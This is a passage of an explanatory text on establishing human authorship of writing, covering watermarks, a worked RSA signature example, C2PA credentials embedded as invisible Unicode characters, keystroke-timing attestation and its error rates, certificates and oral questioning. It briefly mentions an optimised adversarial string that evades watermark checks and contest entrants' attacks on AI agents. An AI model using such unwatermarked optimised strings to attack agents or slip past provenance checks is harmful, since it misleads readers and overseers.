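Under the authorship test, a watermark can be a reason to exclude a text if the researcher has decided how much AI involvement is too much. A linguist might exclude a watermarked translation that a researcher studying students' arguments would keep.

A watermark test cannot establish that a text is human. People don't choose their words with a secret key, so human writing has no watermark to find. At most, the test can show that a text matches no known key, which is also true of text from any model that adds no watermark.

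Optimised text can pass for the same reason. The program that found the "Bee Squeak" string did so by swapping tokens, not by having a model generate text. SynthID-Text and similar methods add a watermark only as a model picks each word, so the result of such a search would normally have no watermark, even if the model used in the search watermarks everything it generates. Treating every unmarked text as natural would therefore mean counting "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles" as natural, along with the sentence about Tom.

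## What signatures and records of writing can and cannot show

A watermark can give a researcher a reason to exclude a text, but not to accept one as human. For that, the writer has to supply evidence along with the text. The writer can sign the text, keep a record of how it took shape, or write it in front of a witness, but each of these requires the reader to trust somebody.

### How a digital signature works

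A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. The method has three steps, shown here for a common type of signature known as RSA:

1. To hash the text, a program turns it into a single number, the hash. The same text always gives the same hash.
2. To sign, the signer's program combines the hash with the private key. The result is the signature.
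3. To verify, the reader's program uses the public key to turn the signature back into a hash. It also hashes the text that arrived. If the two hashes match, the signature is valid.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with tiny numbers. Suppose someone wants to sign the reply "ok". A simple hash adds up the letters' positions in the alphabet and takes the remainder after division by 33. Since "o" is 15 and "k" is 11, the hash is 26. Let the private key be 7 and the public key 3. The signature is

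$$26^7 \bmod 33 = 5,$$

where "mod 33" means the remainder after division by 33. The reader receives "ok" and the number 5, and calculates

$$5^3 \bmod 33 = 26.$$

This matches the hash of "ok", so the signature is valid. If somebody had changed the reply to "no", its hash would be 29 and the check would fail.

These numbers are too small to be secure. The nonsense word "ko" also has the hash 26, and anyone who notices that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits. The common hash function SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same output. A valid signature is therefore very strong evidence that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes.

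### Signing text that a model wrote

Now suppose the person asked a chatbot how to answer the invitation and signed its reply, "ok". The hash is still 26, the signature is still 5, and the reader's check still succeeds, because the calculation doesn't depend on who chose the words.

The holder of a signing key doesn't have to be a person. An office can give its mail server a key to sign every automatic notice. A thief who copies a private key can sign as its owner. Linking a public key to a name also requires trusting whoever checked the owner's identity.

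The signer can add a statement, such as "I wrote this without AI", and sign that too. The signature then shows that the key holder approved the statement. But Schnell notes that a valid signature doesn't establish that the recorded history is true or complete. Its main benefit is accountability, because someone who signs a false statement will find it hard to deny having made it.

A signature also applies to every copy of a string. If the manager in the first office signs only "The meeting has moved to Thursday, please confirm" and a statement that she wrote it, anyone can attach her statement and signature to the identical sentence that a model generated in the second office, and the signature will verify there too. She can prevent this by including the date and recipient in what she signs, which ties the signature to one message, but it still doesn't show how she came up with the words.

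### How Content Credentials attach to text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes Content Credentials, a standard way of packaging signed statements about a file. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls these statements "assertions". A program gathers them into a claim and signs it on the signer's behalf, and the whole package is called a manifest. An assertion can record, for example, that a program created or opened the file, or that a generative model produced it. Under C2PA's implementation guidance, a manifest can also include a trusted timestamp, which proves that the file existed by a certain time.

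Image files have space for extra data that viewers don't see, but plain text consists only of characters. Version 2.4 of the standard offers three ways around this, which Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes. (Encypher, which describes itself as the author of C2PA's text specification, also sells services for signing text.)

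- A program can add the manifest to the end of the text as invisible characters.
- In source code and similar files, it can put a marked block in a comment or in the header. The block contains either the manifest or a link to it.
- On a web page, it can put the manifest or a link in the part of the HTML file that browsers don't display.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally follow a visible character and change its appearance, such as by choosing between two forms of an emoji. There are 256 of them, so each can stand for one byte of the manifest. A 2,000-byte manifest would add more than 2,000 invisible characters to the message about Thursday, which has 49 visible ones.

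According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another software library, the standard recommends the invisible characters only when no other method is feasible. C2PA also allows publishers to keep manifests in a separate repository.

### What survives copying, retyping and reformatting

The invisible characters are meant to survive copying and pasting the text, since they are copied along with it. The table shows what will probably happen to a manifest embedded in the text or file in some common situations.

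| What someone does | Invisible characters | Comment block | HTML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies all the visible text and pastes it elsewhere | Usually survives | Survives if the person also copies the block | Lost |
| Copies one paragraph from the middle | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Retypes the text | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Changes a word in the original file | Stays, but no longer matches | Stays, but no longer matches | Stays, but no longer matches |

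Reformatting can also break the match. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The invisible-character method gives both forms the same hash, because pasting may turn one into the other. But if a word processor turns straight quotation marks into curly ones, the text no longer matches its manifest. The comment-block method hashes the file's bytes exactly as stored, apart from the block, so even changing the line-ending characters breaks the match.

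A lost manifest isn't a sign of dishonesty, because someone can lose it by accident when retyping a signed paragraph from a printout. A watermark survives retyping.

The invisible characters have also caused a dispute with the people who maintain Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers use. The discussion paper *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) points out that C2PA's method uses valid characters in a way that violates Unicode's requirements. Minutes from the Unicode Consortium also record concerns about fragility and security, and a recommendation to set up a formal liaison with C2PA.

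In March, Freytag, Davis and Scherer (2026) proposed in *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* that software should display misplaced selectors as missing characters, which usually look like empty boxes. They argue that invisible characters can hide information from users and help attackers. The Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode® 18.0.0* acknowledges that earlier versions weren't completely clear on this and adds clearer wording. If email programs followed the March proposal, the message about Thursday could appear with more than 2,000 boxes after it.

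### Recording how someone writes

Content Credentials can carry a statement about how a text was produced, but someone still has to gather evidence for it. Process attestation means recording that evidence during the writing, such as saved drafts or keystroke timings.

The idea behind keystroke timing is that people who compose a text have to think of the next words, while people who copy one only have to read them. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, measures this with a rank correlation. A program ranks the words by difficulty, for instance by how surprising they are, and ranks the pauses before them by length. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$, and there are $n$ words with no ties, the correlation is

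$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means the longest pauses always come before the hardest words, and 0 means there's no such tendency. In the invented example below, one person composes a sentence and another copies it.

| Word | Difficulty (5 = hardest) | Pause when composing | Pause when copying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 1 | 180 ms | 160 ms |
| dog | 3 | 250 ms | 155 ms |
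| ate | 4 | 170 ms | 150 ms |
| my | 2 | 140 ms | 170 ms |
| dissertation | 5 | 900 ms | 180 ms |

The correlation is 0.5 for the person composing and 0.1 for the person copying. Condrey reports typical values of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. But the two ranges come largely from different collections, with different people doing different tasks, so some of the gap may not be due to composing.

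Condrey's main test used essays by 4,971 writers. A simple classifier was trained to distinguish genuine composing from four kinds of cheating, which ranged from pasting in a text to imitating human timing. It used seven features of the typing, such as how often the writer paused and how much the gaps between keystrokes varied. Condrey tested it on each writer after training it on the others. Its AUC (called AUROC in the discussion of detectors) was 0.83, which means it ranked a random genuine session above a random fake 83% of the time.

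An AUC of 0.83 is too low to justify accusing anyone. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that wrongly rejected 5% of genuine writers would catch only about 38% of the fakes, and one that wrongly rejected 1% would catch about 16%.

The figure combines all four kinds of cheating, so it also doesn't measure how well the classifier separates composing from copying. The obvious experiment would have the same people compose one text and copy another, but Condrey leaves it for future work. The two most useful features were general measures of how typing rhythm varies, not the link between pauses and difficult words.

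Condrey works for Writerslogic, a company that develops process attestation software, so independent evidence would be particularly valuable, and some exists. Condrey cites a 2025 study by Mehta and colleagues in which classifiers scored above 97 on F1, while human judges did no better than chance. Condrey's papers give conflicting accounts of whether the fakes in that study came from people copying AI text or from software inserting it. Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that keystroke-based detectors in large writing tests treated demographic groups almost equally, apart from small differences by gender.

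Condrey concluded in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (January 2026) that typing timing can show that a person operated the keyboard, but not that the person originated the words. The later study relates the timing to the content to try to get around this. Condrey estimates that preparing a convincing performance of a 1,500-word text would take 30 to 60 minutes, about as long as writing it, but this is a guess based on the steps involved. That much preparation would deter a student in a hurry more than someone with a lot to gain.

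### Proving that a record looks human without revealing it

Keystroke records can reveal more than authorship. Condrey cites research linking typing patterns to early Parkinson's disease, and a study in which a program recognised emotional states from keystrokes with 77–88% accuracy. A writer might reasonably not want a publisher to have such data.

In *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, Condrey (2026) proposes keeping the record on the writer's own computer. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing the data behind it. For example, you could prove you're over 18 without giving your date of birth.

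In Condrey's design, the writer's computer creates a checkpoint every 30 seconds by summarising the typing in 12 numbers, hashing the current document, and running a slow calculation. Each step of the calculation depends on the result of the one before, so nobody can fake an hour of writing in a minute by using more computers. The computer then proves that the 12 numbers fall within normal human ranges, that the checkpoints are in order, and that they belong to this document. The publisher learns only whether the proof is valid.

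On a recent Apple laptop, generating the proofs for a one-hour session took 23.4 seconds. An older laptop needed about 70 seconds. Checking a proof takes 8.2 milliseconds, and each proof is 256 bytes. If the publisher stores one for each of the 120 checkpoints, a session needs about 30 KB.

The system also needs a one-time setup in which several participants create shared numbers from secrets and then delete the secrets. If all of them kept their secrets and worked together, they could forge proofs, but one participant who deletes their secret is enough to prevent this.

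Even with a perfect setup, the proof shows only that numbers within the right ranges exist. The writer controls the computer that holds them and could have invented them. The design is also meant to show that some person composed the text, not which one, so a writer who wants credit has to add an ordinary signature.

Condrey evaluated the design only with simulated cheating. The basic version accepted nearly every session from the three most capable simulated cheats. With extra checks, cheats passed between 67% and 74% of individual checkpoints. Condrey treats the 120 checkpoints in an hour as equivalent to 96 independent ones, which puts the chance of passing them all below one in a trillion:

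$$0.74^{96} \approx 3 \times 10^{-13}.$$

The same reasoning would reject most honest writers. If the 12 numbers follow bell curves, each range covers 99.73% of people. If they are also independent, a genuine checkpoint passes all 12 ranges with a probability of $0.9973^{12}$, or about 97%, and only about 4% of honest sessions would pass 96 independent checkpoints. But the checkpoints probably aren't independent, because a typical typist would pass nearly all of them and an unusual one would fail repeatedly. A fake that passes once might therefore also pass nearly every time, so its chance of success could be much closer to 74% than to one in a trillion.

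The ranges come from 168,000 people copying short phrases, so they can't distinguish composing from copying. To do that, Condrey adds a test of how much the writer revises. At one setting, the test wrongly rejected 4.1% of genuine writers and accepted 6.3% of people who only retyped a text. If 100 of 1,000 students retyped AI essays and these rates held, the test would catch about 94 of them and wrongly reject about 37 of the other 900, so more than a quarter of its rejections would be mistakes. The reliability of these rates is hard to judge because Condrey reports that the collection behind them has 143 writers in this paper but 10 in the keystroke study.

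Identifying text that mixes human and AI writing remains an unsolved problem. If someone writes most of an essay and pastes in a few AI paragraphs, the pasted passages can look like unusually large revisions. Conversely, when a novelist types up a clean copy of her handwritten draft, she makes few revisions and pauses little, so the record looks like copying even though she composed every word.

### Certificates and penalties

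A simpler approach is to ask writers whether they used AI and penalise those who lie. The Authors Guild, an organisation for American writers, does roughly this with its "Human Authored" mark for books. Authors declare that a person wrote the text and receive a licence to use the mark. The Guild issues the certificate mainly on the author's word. The obvious penalties for a false declaration are losing the licence and public embarrassment.

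Whether a penalty deters lying depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false certificate is worth an amount $G$ to a writer, who keeps it even if caught. If the chance of getting caught is $p$, a writer who cares only about money will be deterred when the penalty $L$ satisfies

$$L > \frac{G}{p}.$$

If the certificate brings in an extra $2,000 and one false declaration in twenty is detected, the penalty has to exceed $40,000 to deter lying. If half are detected, it only has to exceed $4,000. False declarations are difficult to detect from the finished text alone, especially when the writer has edited the model's draft. An organisation that can ask for drafts and notes should catch more of them, so it can set smaller penalties.

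A certificate also helps a reader only if honest writers are more likely to have one than people who publish AI-written books. Suppose people wrote 6,000 of 10,000 books and models wrote the rest. If 10% of the human writers get a certificate, 600 of their books have one. If 1% of the people publishing AI books lie to get one, 40 of their books have one too, so about 6% of the certified books are AI-written. If 10% of them lie, the share is 40%, the same as among all the books, and the certificate doesn't help the reader. People who publish AI books may have more reason to want a certificate than a well-known novelist whose readers already trust her.

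A certificate also needs a rule about how much AI help a writer may use, which raises the problem of mixed authorship again. If the rule allows AI grammar correction, the certificate does not show that the writer chose every word and punctuation mark.

### Supervised writing and oral questioning

The most direct evidence of who composed a text comes from watching the person write it. If students write an essay by hand in a room without phones, a teacher can be confident that they chose the words. The teacher only has to trust the supervision, not a company's software or a student's statement. A student could still have memorised an AI-written paragraph, but an unexpected question makes this much harder.

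Supervision works only for text written in the room. It can show that a student is able to write a good essay, but not that the student wrote last week's essay. It also produces elicited language, which is a drawback for linguists.

Oral questioning can provide evidence about text that already exists. Schnell shows that the formula for a detector's smallest possible error, $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$, also applies to a series of questions. TV is then the distance between the answers of students who wrote their own essay and those who submitted a model's, and the teacher can increase it by asking better questions. Suppose 95% of the first group and 85% of the second can say what their essay is about. The distance is 0.10, and even the best possible judge is wrong 45% of the time. If the teacher instead asks why the student chose one example over another, perhaps 90% of the first group and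 40% of the second give a good answer. The distance is then 0.50, and the smallest possible error is 25%.

A teacher who chooses each question after hearing the last answer can do at least as well as one with a fixed list, because she can always ask the questions on the list. She can also follow up on a vague answer or ask where a quotation came from.

But answers depend on more than authorship. Schnell mentions time pressure, verbal fluency and familiarity with the format. If a nervous student who wrote the essay has only a 60% chance of explaining the example well, the distance in the calculation above falls to 0.20 and the smallest error rises to 40%. A confident student who has carefully studied a model's essay may also answer very well. This is a problem if the question is who chose the words, but not for the many teachers who mainly want to know whether the student understands the subject.

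### Surveillance and exclusion

These kinds of evidence burden different people. A 15-minute conversation with each of 150 students takes a teacher 37.5 hours per assignment. Keystroke records cost almost nothing, but students have to accept monitoring while they write.

Condrey acknowledges that students expect teachers to judge their words rather than their pauses, and recommends that students be free to refuse recording without losing marks. They could defend their work orally instead. A program can also round timings down to the nearest 5 milliseconds, which blurs the rhythm that might identify a typist but barely changes a two-second pause. The zero-knowledge proposal, by contrast, assumes that institutions will require proof and treat a refusal as a failure. A student could then keep the keystroke data private but would have no real choice about recording it.

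Keystroke methods also work badly for many people. Someone who dictates produces no keystrokes while composing, and someone who uses a screen reader or types by eye movement produces timings that partly reflect the device. Slow typists may pause between letters for reasons unrelated to thought. People writing in a second language pause over difficult words even when copying, so copied text could look composed. Condrey warns against applying limits based on English to other writing systems, so the methods can't be used on Ozaman's Kazakh writers until someone studies Kazakh typing.

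Accepting a wider range of typing makes the system less accurate. When Condrey widened the acceptable ranges from two to four standard deviations on either side of the average, simulated accuracy fell from 96.1% to 91.5%. But the narrower ranges would exclude about 5% of people on each feature if typing followed a bell curve, and people who are old, disabled or using unfamiliar equipment would probably be excluded more often.

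None of this helps verify the large amount of human writing that already exists without signatures. Somebody could sign an old letter today, but a timestamp from 2026 would show only that the letter existed by 2026, when a model could have written it. Only a timestamp or stored copy from before ChatGPT rules out that possibility. Researchers who want old human text will have to keep relying on archives and dates, even if everyone starts signing what they write.

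### Using this evidence in the authorship test

With signatures and records, a researcher using the authorship test can give three answers instead of two: human, not human, or undecided. The table applies these answers to the message about Thursday.

| What happened | Evidence that comes with the message | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manager composed it | Her signed statement that she wrote it | Human, if the reader trusts her and believes that the key is hers |
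| A model generated the notice | A signed credential naming the model | Not human, if the reader trusts the software that made the credential |
| The employee copied it from a model | None | Undecided |
| The employee copied it from a model | Her signed statement that she composed it | Human, wrongly, if the reader trusts her |

A researcher who says that people wrote a collection of texts should state what readers have to trust. Valid signatures are weak evidence of human authorship if any program can hold a key, because an optimiser could then sign every candidate text it produces. A report that students wrote the texts by hand under supervision is much stronger evidence, though it describes an unusual kind of writing.

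Most people don't sign their messages, so a researcher who treated all unsigned text as machine-written would reject nearly everything that people write. Leaving unsigned text undecided avoids this mistake, but a filter eventually has to accept or reject each message. A linguist who keeps only text with good records will study people who have the right software and don't mind being monitored, whose writing may not be typical of what people write.

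Good records of human authorship also don't make a text harmless. If the contest entrants who attacked AI agents had signed their messages and written them under supervision, the authorship test would classify those attacks as natural with more confidence than it could almost any ordinary email.
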